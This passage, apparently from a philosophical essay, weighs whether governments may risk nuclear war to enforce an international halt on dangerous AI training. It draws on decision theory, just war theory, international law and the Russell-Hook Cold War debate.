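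The natural reason for refusing a swap is that value has a ceiling, so a life of 10¹⁰ extra years is already nearly as good as any life could be. But suppose someone must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years are close enough to the ceiling, the person would choose the first gamble, giving up the chance of vastly more happy years to avoid a possible extra second of misery.

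A ceiling on the value of the whole world is stranger, because the benefit of helping people today would then depend on how close the world already was to the ceiling, and therefore on how well people lived in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes the same objection with ancient Egypt, arguing that a government should not need to study how well ancient Egyptians lived to decide whether to save lives now.

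He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two odd results. One is that doubling every stake can reverse a judgement. Someone might prefer saving one life for certain to a 90% chance of saving two, yet prefer a 90% chance of saving four lives to saving two for certain. The other is extreme sensitivity to tiny differences in probability. For some pair of almost identical probabilities, an astronomical benefit at the lower one would be no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

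Limits on how bad an outcome can be are even harder to defend. If losses beyond some size hardly count, it becomes reasonable to gamble with them, and Beckstead and Thomas find this willingness to risk disaster especially implausible. A government that thought this way might see little difference between losing a billion lives and losing ten billion, and so accept a high risk of the larger loss for a small chance of a smaller one.

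Accepting fanaticism has drawbacks too. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, although every possible outcome is finite. A reckless person would therefore trade any outcome for another chance at the gamble, so they rank the gamble above every one of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar gamble exists for any reckless theory, not only for expected value. Such theories also rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. Someone who accepted one and thought humanity had a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting forever would have to judge a nuclear war almost entirely by its effect on that chance.

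Critics of fanaticism therefore have no rival theory without absurd results. They can still reasonably refuse to follow expected value in extreme cases, but they have to say which cases are extreme.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The most popular way to draw that line is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the French naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at one in 10,000. Under this rule, Pascal would have kept his wallet. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that it would also help people with absolute moral rules, because almost any action carries some tiny chance of breaking one.

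The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore very small probabilities because they have finite time and cannot calculate probabilities precisely. Any usable decision rule must therefore allow a margin of error. Everyone may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero, so with a margin of error they may also ignore one whose probability is slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs its own margin of error. If people may ignore anything below ε, they may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

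Bradley Monton argues that people only live once. Expected value is a good guide to a long series of bets, because wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion bet to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life. He thinks it has less force in ethics, where countless people make separate choices and the rare successes can make up for the failures. Monton's argument seems stronger here, because Wilkinson's reply fits charitable donations better than nuclear war. When one donor's gamble fails, other donors can still try, but a full-scale war would stop everyone from trying again for a long time, and extinction would stop them permanently.

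A bigger difficulty is that the rule's answer depends on how people divide up a danger. Suppose 10,000 training runs each have one chance in 100,000 of killing everyone. Each risk falls below Buffon's line, but together they come to about 9.5%. A government that judged each run separately would ignore this serious danger, and it could ignore the nuclear risk of its airstrikes in the same way. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme results at either end of a range, but the repaired rule still has a cut-off, and just below it no prize can make up for losing a trillionth of a percentage point of probability.

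People also have poor instincts about small risks. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A 1% probability is not tiny, and someone who dismisses a 1% risk of extinction as fanciful may be making the same mistake. Broome (2013) argues in *A small chance of disaster* that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, but that finding out whether it is requires a moral judgement of how bad the disaster would be.

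### Two versions of the argument

The charge of fanaticism fails against the version of the argument that counts only people alive now. In that version, a halt that averts 10 percentage points of extinction risk breaks even at about 17 points of added nuclear risk. These probabilities, roughly one in ten and one in six, are too large to be excluded by any proposed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. The stakes are also limited, because extinction cannot kill more people than are alive.

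If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead, and the halt lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, from 10% to 9.9999%, the expected gain is 10 billion lives, twice the toll of a war that kills 5 billion. Maximizing expected value would then favor the halt even if it were certain to cause that war, provided humanity was sure to survive. With the largest future Greaves and MacAskill considered, 10⁴⁵ lives, a reduction of one in 10³⁵ would give the same expected gain. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses similar reasoning to ask for a pint, since any everyday act has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival.

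The charge of fanaticism holds against this second version. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the war would kill 5 billion people and make no difference to whether AI killed everyone. Defenders could answer that voting also has a tiny chance of changing the result and nobody calls voters fanatics, which is how the EA Forum page defends work on the long-term future. But a wasted vote takes an hour of one person's time, while a war that made no difference to AI would still kill billions.

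Ignoring improbable outcomes would not block this trade, because the probability of extinction is about 10% whether or not the war happens, far above any cut-off. The war changes that probability only slightly, so a critic would have to apply the cut-off to differences in probability. That would also rule out voting, unless the critic considered what voters achieve together. According to a summary of her working paper, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not by itself refute longtermism.

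Yudkowsky and his allies make an argument much closer to the first version. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain without a halt, and Scher and colleagues start from 10%. Even the lowest estimate of the extinction risk averted by using force against a small state is 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500, which is 2,000 times as large as a millionth. Yudkowsky's Russian example, in which a nuclear reply is certain, is extreme because he estimates the danger to be so high. He would be accepting a nuclear war to avoid near-certain extinction, which is a mistake if his estimate is wrong but isn't fanatical.

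The argument moves towards the second version when its supporters use the size of the future to make up for doubts about whether airstrikes would work. A longtermist can defend adding two percentage points of nuclear risk to avert a fiftieth of a point of extinction risk, or one chance in 5,000. That chance is small but not absurd. Someone who would still support the strike at one chance in a billion is no longer relying on evidence about AI.

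The same slide can happen if governments decide strike by strike. If 1,000 rogue datacentres contributed equally to 8 percentage points of extinction risk, destroying one would reduce that risk by one chance in 12,500. If we count only people alive today, that would justify adding barely a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. The case for enforcement is much stronger if one strike deters the operators of many other datacentres, so its supporters have to show that it would.

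### Nuclear war also carries a small chance of extinction

Anyone who gives weight to a small chance of extinction from AI has to do the same for nuclear war. The second version assumed that humanity was certain to survive a nuclear war. If there is a 1% chance that nobody survives, a halt that makes war certain adds 10,000 times as much extinction risk as the one in a million it removes. The halt would then break even at an added risk of nuclear war of only about one in 10,000, or one in 1,000 if the chance that nobody survives is 0.1%. The supposedly fanatical longtermist would therefore reject a halt that made war certain, because it would be more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

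The calculation would favor a near-certain war only if the chance that nobody survived were below about one in a million, and no one knows enough about nuclear winter to say that it is. Longtermists therefore avoid the worst conclusion, but their reasoning is still fanatical because a tiny probability decides the matter, now against the war.

Critics of the halt must be consistent too. Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's case because the danger from AI is speculative cannot rely on a one-in-a-thousand chance that a nuclear war would end the species. If the risk of nuclear war rises by 0.5 percentage points, and such a war has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors, the added chance of extinction is one in 20,000. A critic who applies Buffon's cut-off should ignore a chance that small. The billions of deaths would still be reason enough to object to many strikes.

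With an effect of only about a millionth, it is also impossible to know whether the threat would raise or lower extinction risk. If it drove even one laboratory to hide its work, the risk could rise by more than a millionth. An expected value calculation is not a useful guide when the sign of its main term is a guess.

### Rules that do without exact probabilities

There are reasonable decision rules other than maximizing expected value. Stefánsson suggests in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on whether people have numerical probabilities, know only which dangers are more likely, or know neither.

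Maximin is a rule for people who don't know how likely each outcome is. They choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) treats maximin as one form of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete.

Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst case. If AI could kill everyone and nuclear war could not, it recommends an enforced halt that works, even if the halt made nuclear war almost certain and the danger from AI were one in a trillion. That makes it more extreme than expected value. But a halt can fail, so extinction by AI is possible with or without one. The worst cases are then equal, and maximin has no recommendation. The same happens if nuclear war might kill everyone. Maximin therefore gives a clear answer only if we assume that some kinds of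 extinction are impossible.

Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, worked on a similar problem during the Cold War. A superpower could keep its nuclear deterrent and risk nuclear war, or give it up and run a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka thought that neither expected value nor maximin was a plausible guide to such a choice. He proposed the disaster avoidance principle instead, which is to choose the option least likely to end in any disaster. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible even for a utilitarian.

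For AI, the principle favours an enforced halt if it averts more extinction risk than the nuclear risk it adds. This is stricter than expected value, which accepts up to about 1.7 percentage points of added nuclear risk for each point of extinction risk averted, even when only present lives count. The principle also needs less information, because a government only has to know which of the two changes is bigger.

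The principle supports force against a small state without nuclear weapons, because stopping an attempted breakout averts at least 2.4 points of extinction risk and adds at most one point of nuclear risk. It mostly does not support force against a great power. If a threat adds two points of nuclear risk, and a failed threat makes AI slightly more dangerous, the threat would have to work at least one time in three for the principle to support it, but the most optimistic estimate in the previous section was one in four.

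Kavka's principle is flawed because it treats all disasters alike. It would forbid a government to raise the risk of a regional war that would kill 50 million people by three percentage points in order to lower the risk of extinction by two, and few people would agree with that. The principle suits the choice between full-scale nuclear war and extinction only if the two are comparably bad, as they are for someone who counts only present lives.

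Kavka's defence of nuclear deterrence can also count against Yudkowsky, even though some readers cite deterrence to defend him. Kavka justified deterrence by accepting a small chance of the worse disaster to avoid a larger chance of the lesser one. In the dispute over datacentres, extinction is the worse disaster, so the same reasoning can favour accepting a small risk of extinction from AI when removing it would make nuclear war much more likely.

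### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Many people take less risk than maximizing expected value would require. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a donor who can protect either a bird reserve that is certain to gain ten new species or one with a 60% chance of gaining twenty and a 40% chance of gaining none. The second reserve has the higher expected gain, twelve species, but many people would choose the first, and this does not seem unreasonable.

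The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for such caution. The method ranks the possible results from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this equals expected value. A cautious person has an *r* that shrinks probabilities, such as *r*(*p*) = *p*². With this function, the uncertain bird reserve is worth 0.6² × 20 = 7.2 species, less than the certain ten.

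For a war that kills 5 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive and that the rest survive, the value of a policy in billions of lives is

*r*(chance of avoiding extinction) × 3.3 + *r*(chance of avoiding both disasters) × 5

The next table gives the largest nuclear risk that a halt could carry and still be justified, assuming no other nuclear risk exists. The last column uses *r*(*p*) = *p*².

| Change in extinction risk | Expected value | Buchak's rule |
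|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| From 10% to 0 | 16.6% | 17.3% |
| From 50% to 40% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| From 37% to 0 | 61% | 100% |

Caution favours the halt because it gives extra weight to the worst result, which here is extinction. The effect is negligible when the risk is low, so in the central example a threat against a great power would still have to work about a quarter of the time. But a cautious person who thought the danger was 37% and that a strike would remove it completely could accept a strike that was certain to start a war, whereas someone maximising expected value would need to think the danger was 60%. A cautious pessimist is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's Russian example than a risk-neutral one.

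Buchak's rule is still fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas point out that *r* can shrink a tiny probability but not to zero, so a large enough stake can still make up for the reduction. In the version where war is certain and the benefit is cutting a 10% danger by a millionth, the cautious reasoner would accept roughly twice the loss from war that expected value allows.

Buchak also thinks that people who choose on behalf of others should be cautious by default, which would apply to governments. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that this principle gives no guidance when different options bring different people into existence, because no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk works in such cases. The objection doesn't affect the table, which counts only people who already exist.

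Caution can have the opposite effect if some future would be worse than extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a case in which humanity might survive for a billion years with ten billion people alive at a time, either in great happiness or in unremitting misery. Pettigrew gives the long happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000, the long miserable one 1 in 10 million, and extinction within a century 1 in 100. Most of the remaining probability goes to a middling future.

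He then compares a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount, peacefully and painlessly. Lowering the risk makes both long futures slightly more likely, but the happy one gains a hundred times as much probability as the miserable one, so expected value favours lowering it. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², however, the happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion, while the miserable future's weight doubles to two in 10 million. The cautious choice is then the charity that raises the risk of extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to think this refutes the longtermist's values or ethics, and remains neutral about whether they should.

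By this reasoning, a cautious longtermist who fears a miserable future should not accept any risk of nuclear war to prevent AI extinction. Preventing extinction would leave open the possibility of the worst future, and a war that left hungry survivors under military rule might make that future more likely. The decision rule is the same as in the table, and the result differs only because the list of outcomes now includes misery.

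The result depends heavily on Pettigrew's numbers. If the long happy future had a probability of 50% and the miserable one 0.5%, the ratio would still be a hundred to one, but the same *r* would favour preventing extinction by a wide margin. A misaligned superintelligence might also keep people alive in terrible conditions, in which case a halt would reduce the chance of the worst outcome instead of preserving it. For someone who counts only people alive now, a miserable future matters only if it begins within their lifetimes.

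*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies to Pettigrew that even strong caution need not favour hastening the end of humanity, because it might be better to reduce future dangers directly. It adds that present choices affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk, so nobody can simply consult future people's attitudes. For supporters of a halt, reducing those dangers would mean designing the inspections and chip controls so that no government could use them to build a permanent tyranny.

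## May governments run this risk on behalf of everyone else?

All of these decision rules judge a policy by its possible results and how likely those results are. They leave out who imposes the risk, who bears it and whether those people agreed to it. A surgeon who killed a healthy visitor and gave the organs to five dying patients would save a net four lives, yet almost nobody thinks he may do it. Critics accuse Yudkowsky's proposal of the same mistake, which they call naive consequentialism, because it adds up the direct results of an act and ignores the rights of the people the act harms.

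### People who have done nothing wrong

The online critic raised this objection with an example in which the coalition bombs Uganda, which never signed its treaty, for training an AI to find a cure for a disease. The critic granted that the coalition could compensate Uganda in some way but thought the bombing would still be wrong. The engineers, guards and patients who suffered would not have attacked anybody.

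Defenders can point out that most medical AI models so far have needed less computing power than Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the project could probably go ahead. The coalition could also let Uganda use the coalition's chips under supervision. The difficulty remains if only a very large general-purpose system would find the cure.

In that case the engineers would be unintentionally endangering other people. In his later work on self-defence, McMahan imagined a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. He argued that the pedestrian may kill the driver as a last resort, because the driver chose an activity that he knew could endanger others. Engineers who knowingly train a dangerous AI are in a similar position, but a cleaner in the datacentre or a patient waiting for the drug is not.

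The datacentre is also much less likely to kill than a car heading straight for someone. If it has one chance in 12,500 of causing extinction, the expected toll is about 660,000 deaths, far more than an airstrike on a remote building would cause. But there is a 12,499 in 12,500 chance that the engineers killed in the strike would have harmed nobody. Quarantine is a closer comparison than self-defence. Governments confine travellers who have done no wrong and are probably healthy, because a few of them could start an epidemic. Most people accept this, but they expect the government to look after the travellers and to use force only on those who insist on leaving. By that standard, inspections and sanctions against Uganda are fairly easy to justify, but bombing is justified only after it has refused every reasonable offer.

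### Countries with no part in the dispute

If a strike led to a nuclear war, most of the famine deaths would probably occur in countries that had no part in the dispute. In the worst scenario that Xia's team modelled, 5.3 billion people have no food. The seven countries under attack had only about 2.1 billion inhabitants, so more than 3 billion of the people without food would live in countries that were not attacked.

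The British philosopher Bertrand Russell raised this objection during the Cold War. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he argued that whatever right a country has to defend its own form of government, it has no right to exterminate millions in countries that want to stay out of the quarrel. He asked how dislike of Communism could entitle anyone to kill people in India and Africa who only wanted to be left alone. He thought democracy would require their consent.

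But people in India and Africa have not consented to the risk from AI either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies human rights law to that risk, which gives people a right not to be killed arbitrarily. It argues that if AI killed people on a vast scale, the question would be whether their deaths were proportionate to a legitimate aim. It's hard to think of an aim that would justify killing everyone. So a government that could stop a reckless developer but does nothing leaves people exposed to a danger they never accepted.

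This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the two risks equivalent. Most people think that imposing a risk needs more justification than failing to stop somebody else from imposing one. Defenders can answer that if Russia retaliated, it would bear most of the blame for the deaths in neutral countries, as a kidnapper does when he shoots his hostages during a police raid. But the police must still take the hostages into account, especially if they know he will shoot. In Yudkowsky's example, the allies know for certain that Russia will retaliate.

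Neutral countries might agree to the allies' policy if asked, but that depends partly on how many of their people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose the policy adds 2 percentage points of nuclear risk and averts 1.5 points of extinction risk. If we count only people alive today and assume a war that kills 5 billion, the policy saves about 25 million lives on balance. But in a country that imports most of its food, where the war would kill 90% of the population, the added risk of war raises each person's chance of dying by 1.8 points, while the reduced risk from AI lowers it by only 1.5. In a country that can feed itself, where the war would kill 20%, the added risk of war raises it by only 0.4 points. The policy therefore makes people in the first country more likely to die and people in the second less likely.

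A coalition could respond by helping vulnerable countries store food and giving them a vote on any strike against a nuclear power. It could not get everyone's consent, since some governments would refuse and others do not represent their people. However, requiring unanimous consent would also forbid developing superintelligence, which many people oppose. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to involve neutral countries in both decisions, but does not by itself favour either side.

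### The tests for a just war

Just war theory concerns when a state may kill for a good cause. It starts from the principle, as a Heritage Foundation (2026) lecture put it, that a nation may not fight merely because it can. Nuclear weapons led many people to dismiss the theory as a relic. According to *The Great Debate*, an editorial in the journal *Worldview*, the Catholic theologian John Courtney Murray replied in 1958 that it was as relevant as before Hiroshima.

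In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a just cause for war is usually resistance to aggression that has happened or is about to happen. Training an AI on one's own territory is not aggression, so supporters of enforcement have to widen the idea of just cause to cover any lethal danger that one state imposes on others, whether or not it intends harm. That seems reasonable for a danger as large as extinction. If a government insisted on running a laboratory that was about to release a deadly virus, its neighbours would surely be justified in acting before the virus escaped.

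The danger from a datacentre may be years away, which makes an attack on it preventive rather than pre-emptive. A government that strikes this early has to rely on a prediction rather than on evidence such as an army massing on its border, and states have often been wrong about their rivals. An early strike also gives up time in which the danger might disappear or diplomacy might work. A general permission for preventive war would let any state attack a rival whose growing power it feared, which would give the rival a reason to attack first.

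Supporters can reply that imminence matters mainly because it shows that force is necessary. If the last chance to stop a danger comes before the danger is imminent, waiting means giving up any defence. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is such a danger, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will be fatal, and afterwards it would be too late. The argument is serious, but governments have misused it. In 2002 the American government declared that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. It invaded Iraq the next year over weapons that did not exist. An alliance using the same reasoning would need much better evidence, such as inspectors' reports that neutral experts had checked.

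Force must also be a last resort. The draft treaty puts sanctions and diplomacy first, but in the version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Article XII* makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A state that feared a training run would probably always think its situation was time-sensitive. The steps before force are also mostly penalties, such as trade restrictions and visa bans. A coalition that had never offered the other country a share in the benefits of safer AI, or a place in joint research, could hardly claim that force was its last resort.

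The test of proportionality resembles the expected value calculation, but many just war theorists give extra weight to harm that an attacker inflicts on innocent people. If a coalition had to prevent at least two expected deaths for each one it caused, and only present lives counted, a threat against a great power that added 2 points of nuclear risk would have to avert 2.4 points of extinction risk instead of 1.2. Even the most favourable estimate was that it would avert 2. Force against a small state's attempted breakout would still be proportionate, because it averts at least 2.4 points of extinction risk and adds at most one point of nuclear risk, which would require averting 1.2. Counting future generations wouldn't easily justify the threat against a great power, since a theory about people's right not to be killed may not give the same weight to people who might never exist.

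To be justified, a war also needs what Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, calls a "reasonable prospect of success". Bombing a small state's datacentre has such a prospect if the coalition controls the supply of chips. A threat with a 1% to 25% chance of stopping a great power does not, unless poor odds count as reasonable when the alternative is extinction. Walzer and others allow hopeless resistance in some cases, such as a people fighting those who are trying to murder it, but that exception is easier to accept when the fighters mainly risk their own lives.

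The last test is who has the authority to use force. Under the treaty, a single member can decide to strike, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, which would make it harder to disguise an ordinary war as protection from AI. Scher and colleagues say such reviews should guard against abuse, but a review after a strike on a nuclear power might come too late to matter.

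One defender of the plan thought the great powers could accept it because the bombs would not fall on them, and compared the plan to the treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons while others promise not to acquire them. That may make the plan easier to adopt, but it weakens the claim that those powers would be acting on humanity's behalf. The comparison also fails because the plan relies on force, while nobody went to war to stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, from building nuclear weapons.

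### Supreme emergency

Walzer allows an exception to his rules. Between 1940 and 1942, Britain bombed German cities partly to hit civilians, which the rules of war forbid. Walzer argued that this might have been permissible while Britain had no other way to hurt Germany and a Nazi victory seemed close, because that victory would have threatened everything decent in human life. He called such a situation a supreme emergency, which requires a danger that is both imminent and extraordinary in kind. He thought the bombing that continued after the danger of defeat had passed was wrong.

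Extinction clearly meets the second condition. Walzer was thinking of the enslavement or extermination of whole peoples, and AI extinction would include every people. But the first condition is difficult to meet. In 1940 the German army was across the English Channel, whereas a rogue datacentre would usually be one danger among many, and its effects would still be unknown. Walzer accepted that leaders in an emergency have to gamble, but said they must choose another way if it has a reasonable chance of working. A coalition that included the United States and China would have many other ways to put pressure on a country.

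The exception could apply if inspectors had good evidence that an AI was rapidly improving itself, that its owners would not stop it, and that it would soon be beyond anyone's control. The danger would then be imminent, and there would be no time for sanctions. Yudkowsky's policy is much broader, because it would permit a strike on a large GPU cluster still under construction.

The exception also covers deliberate attacks on civilians, which he does not propose. His airstrikes would target a building, and people in neutral countries would die only if Russia retaliated. Many philosophers think that causing deaths as a foreseen side effect is easier to justify than aiming at civilians. But a nuclear war could kill thousands of times more people than the bombing of Germany did, so the airstrikes would still need a justification as strong as Walzer's.

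Walzer thought that nuclear deterrence had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. He considered it wrong to threaten whole populations with destruction, but accepted the threat because he saw no safer way to prevent nuclear attack. Supporters of enforcement could make the same argument about AI. However, if an emergency can last indefinitely, almost any government can claim to be in one. A country whose datacentre was bombed might do so to justify a nuclear reply.

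### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against any state, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. The Council can also authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace.

The draft treaty relies on self-defence. It claims that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions", but a datacentre is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, usually citing the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for such an action must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means or moment for deliberation". A training run that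 lasts months does not fit that description. The treaty sets a much weaker requirement, because it applies "imminently" to the start of work on superintelligence rather than to an attack.

A treaty's members could agree to accept strikes on their own territory, but the treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that threatening to strike such a state would be extraordinary, and said a plan that needed every country's signature would not be viable. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the precedent he cited, Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq.

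The law does not give states much protection against reckless AI development either. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that the UN Charter and the laws of war deal badly with what states do in peacetime to prepare disruptive military technology. Even if a state breaks a duty to regulate AI, other states may not respond with force, though they can suspend some of their obligations towards it, for example on trade.

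The Security Council offers a better route. Even though Uganda has not signed an AI treaty, the UN Charter obliges it to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council could declare that AI training above a certain limit threatens peace, ban it everywhere, and authorise force as a last resort. In 2004 it used similar powers to make all states restrict terrorists' and other private groups' access to weapons of mass destruction. This would be lawful, and it would answer much of the complaint that Uganda had no say. But Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so the Council could never lawfully authorise a strike on any of them, and the law permits force most readily where the nuclear risk is lowest.

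In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war. By its president's casting vote, it declined to say whether this was still true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The court also held that the law of neutrality applies to every international war, whatever the weapons. This supports Russell's point about India and Africa, though the court did not say how a state would protect neutral countries from a nuclear winter.

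The opinion matters more for Yudkowsky's advice to announce red lines in advance. The court said that stating a readiness to use force unlawfully is itself an unlawful threat. So publishing a promise to bomb Russian datacentres would probably break the Charter even if the allies never carried it out.

A strike that breaks international law could still be morally justified. Many people thought NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 was justified although the Security Council had not authorised it. But the legal ban on force also reduces the risk of nuclear war, because states that no longer expect others to respect it have more reason to fear them and arm against them. A coalition that broke the ban would have to weigh the damage to it against whatever the strike achieved.

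### Russell, Hook and the atomic bomb

In 1945 only the United States had atomic weapons. Russell expected the Soviet Union to build its own and feared that a far more destructive war would eventually follow. He wanted a world government strong enough to prevent it, and supported the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a powerful alliance should invite the Soviet Union to join and say, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that the Russians would agree.

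People still argue about what Russell was proposing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that he "proposed preventive nuclear strikes" on the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994) shows in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was a threat he expected to work, and argues that this is morally different from a policy one expects to end in war. The philosopher David Blitz goes further in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* and denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war at all. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to obtain a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks the court for it. Yudkowsky's critics similarly turned his conditional threat into a call for nuclear strikes.

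Russell was harsher in private. In a letter to Walter W. Marseille dated 5 May 1948, he doubted that the Russians would yield without war, and expected them to overrun Western Europe, which might be "lost to civilization for centuries". He wrote that war would be worthwhile even so. As with Yudkowsky's tweet, the threat seemed tolerable while its author expected it to succeed, but looked very different once he had accepted the war itself. Russell conceded in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

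Perkins finds four conditions for a justifiable war in an article that Russell wrote in October 1945. A state must have refused to join the world government and be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the government must be democratic, and the purpose must be a system that makes wars less likely. These resemble the tests of last resort, success, authority and just cause. The condition that the war be winnable held only while one side had the bomb. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes Russell later explaining that preventing nuclear war required new methods once the Soviet Union had caught up. By the same reasoning, a threat against Uganda might meet his conditions, but a threat against Russia would not.

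The West never issued the ultimatum, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two sides avoided nuclear war. Perkins concludes that Russell had underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence. This outcome is a good reason to doubt anyone who says the only choices are war now or disaster later, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two sides came close to nuclear war more than once.

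Russell also had better options. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to form one without it and let it join later. The diplomat George Kennan warned that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to give way even when they thought it sensible. A group of countries that halted their own AI training, controlled the supply of chips and kept inviting others to join would be following something like Einstein's approach. The weakness of this approach for AI is that a single outsider with enough chips could still build superintelligence, and building it could be enough to cause extinction, which was not true of a Soviet bomb.

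By 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and Russell had become a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament. That April the American philosopher Sidney Hook published *Foreign Policy for Survival* in *The New Leader*. The magazine's editor, Levitas (1958), wrote to Russell about it, and Russell and Hook then debated there whether avoiding Soviet rule justified risking nuclear war.

In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell says that Hook thought Soviet domination so dreadful that the end of the human race would be better. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that it may be immensely better than the past if people survive. He pointed out that Genghis Khan's rule was horrible but Kublai Khan's, a generation later, was admirable. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples and that his own argument was not strictly logical. But *Has Man a Future?*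 puts the main point well, that tyrannies have fallen or reformed in the past and nothing can improve in a world of corpses.

Hook's own writing makes a stronger case than Russell's summary of it. Hook (1962) called the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", because the balance of terror had so far prevented both. He expected that Soviet leaders would never start a war they were not sure to win easily. If war did come, he thought it dogmatic to predict that it would destroy all life. He also argued that if fear of a nuclear holocaust justified giving in, people who had died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight. Today's estimates of the physical effects of nuclear war are closer to Hook's view than to the more alarming warnings of Russell's time.

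Russell and Hook disagreed about risking extinction to avoid a tyranny that people could have outlived, whereas Yudkowsky wants to risk a war that people would probably outlive in order to avoid extinction. Russell's argument that things can improve only while human beings exist therefore supports Yudkowsky's ranking of extinction as worse than nuclear war, even though Russell used it against nuclear risk. Because the stakes are reversed, nobody can defend enforcement by pointing out that governments ran similar risks in the Cold War, or condemn it simply because those risks were reckless. Russell's objection on behalf of neutral countries applies to both cases, since a nuclear winter would reach India and Africa whatever the war was about.

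The reversal holds only if the danger is extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI because the rival might lose control of it, or might keep control and dominate everyone else. The second fear is close to Hook's fear of Soviet rule, and Russell's reply applies to it, although a regime with superintelligence might be much harder to outlast than Genghis Khan's, since its AI enforcers would never grow old or change sides. A neutral country would have good reason to support a strike that stopped an AI from killing everyone, but far less reason to risk famine to keep one great power from getting ahead of another. A coalition that wanted neutral countries' support would have to show that it was acting on the first fear, most convincingly by stopping its own training before it threatened anyone else's.
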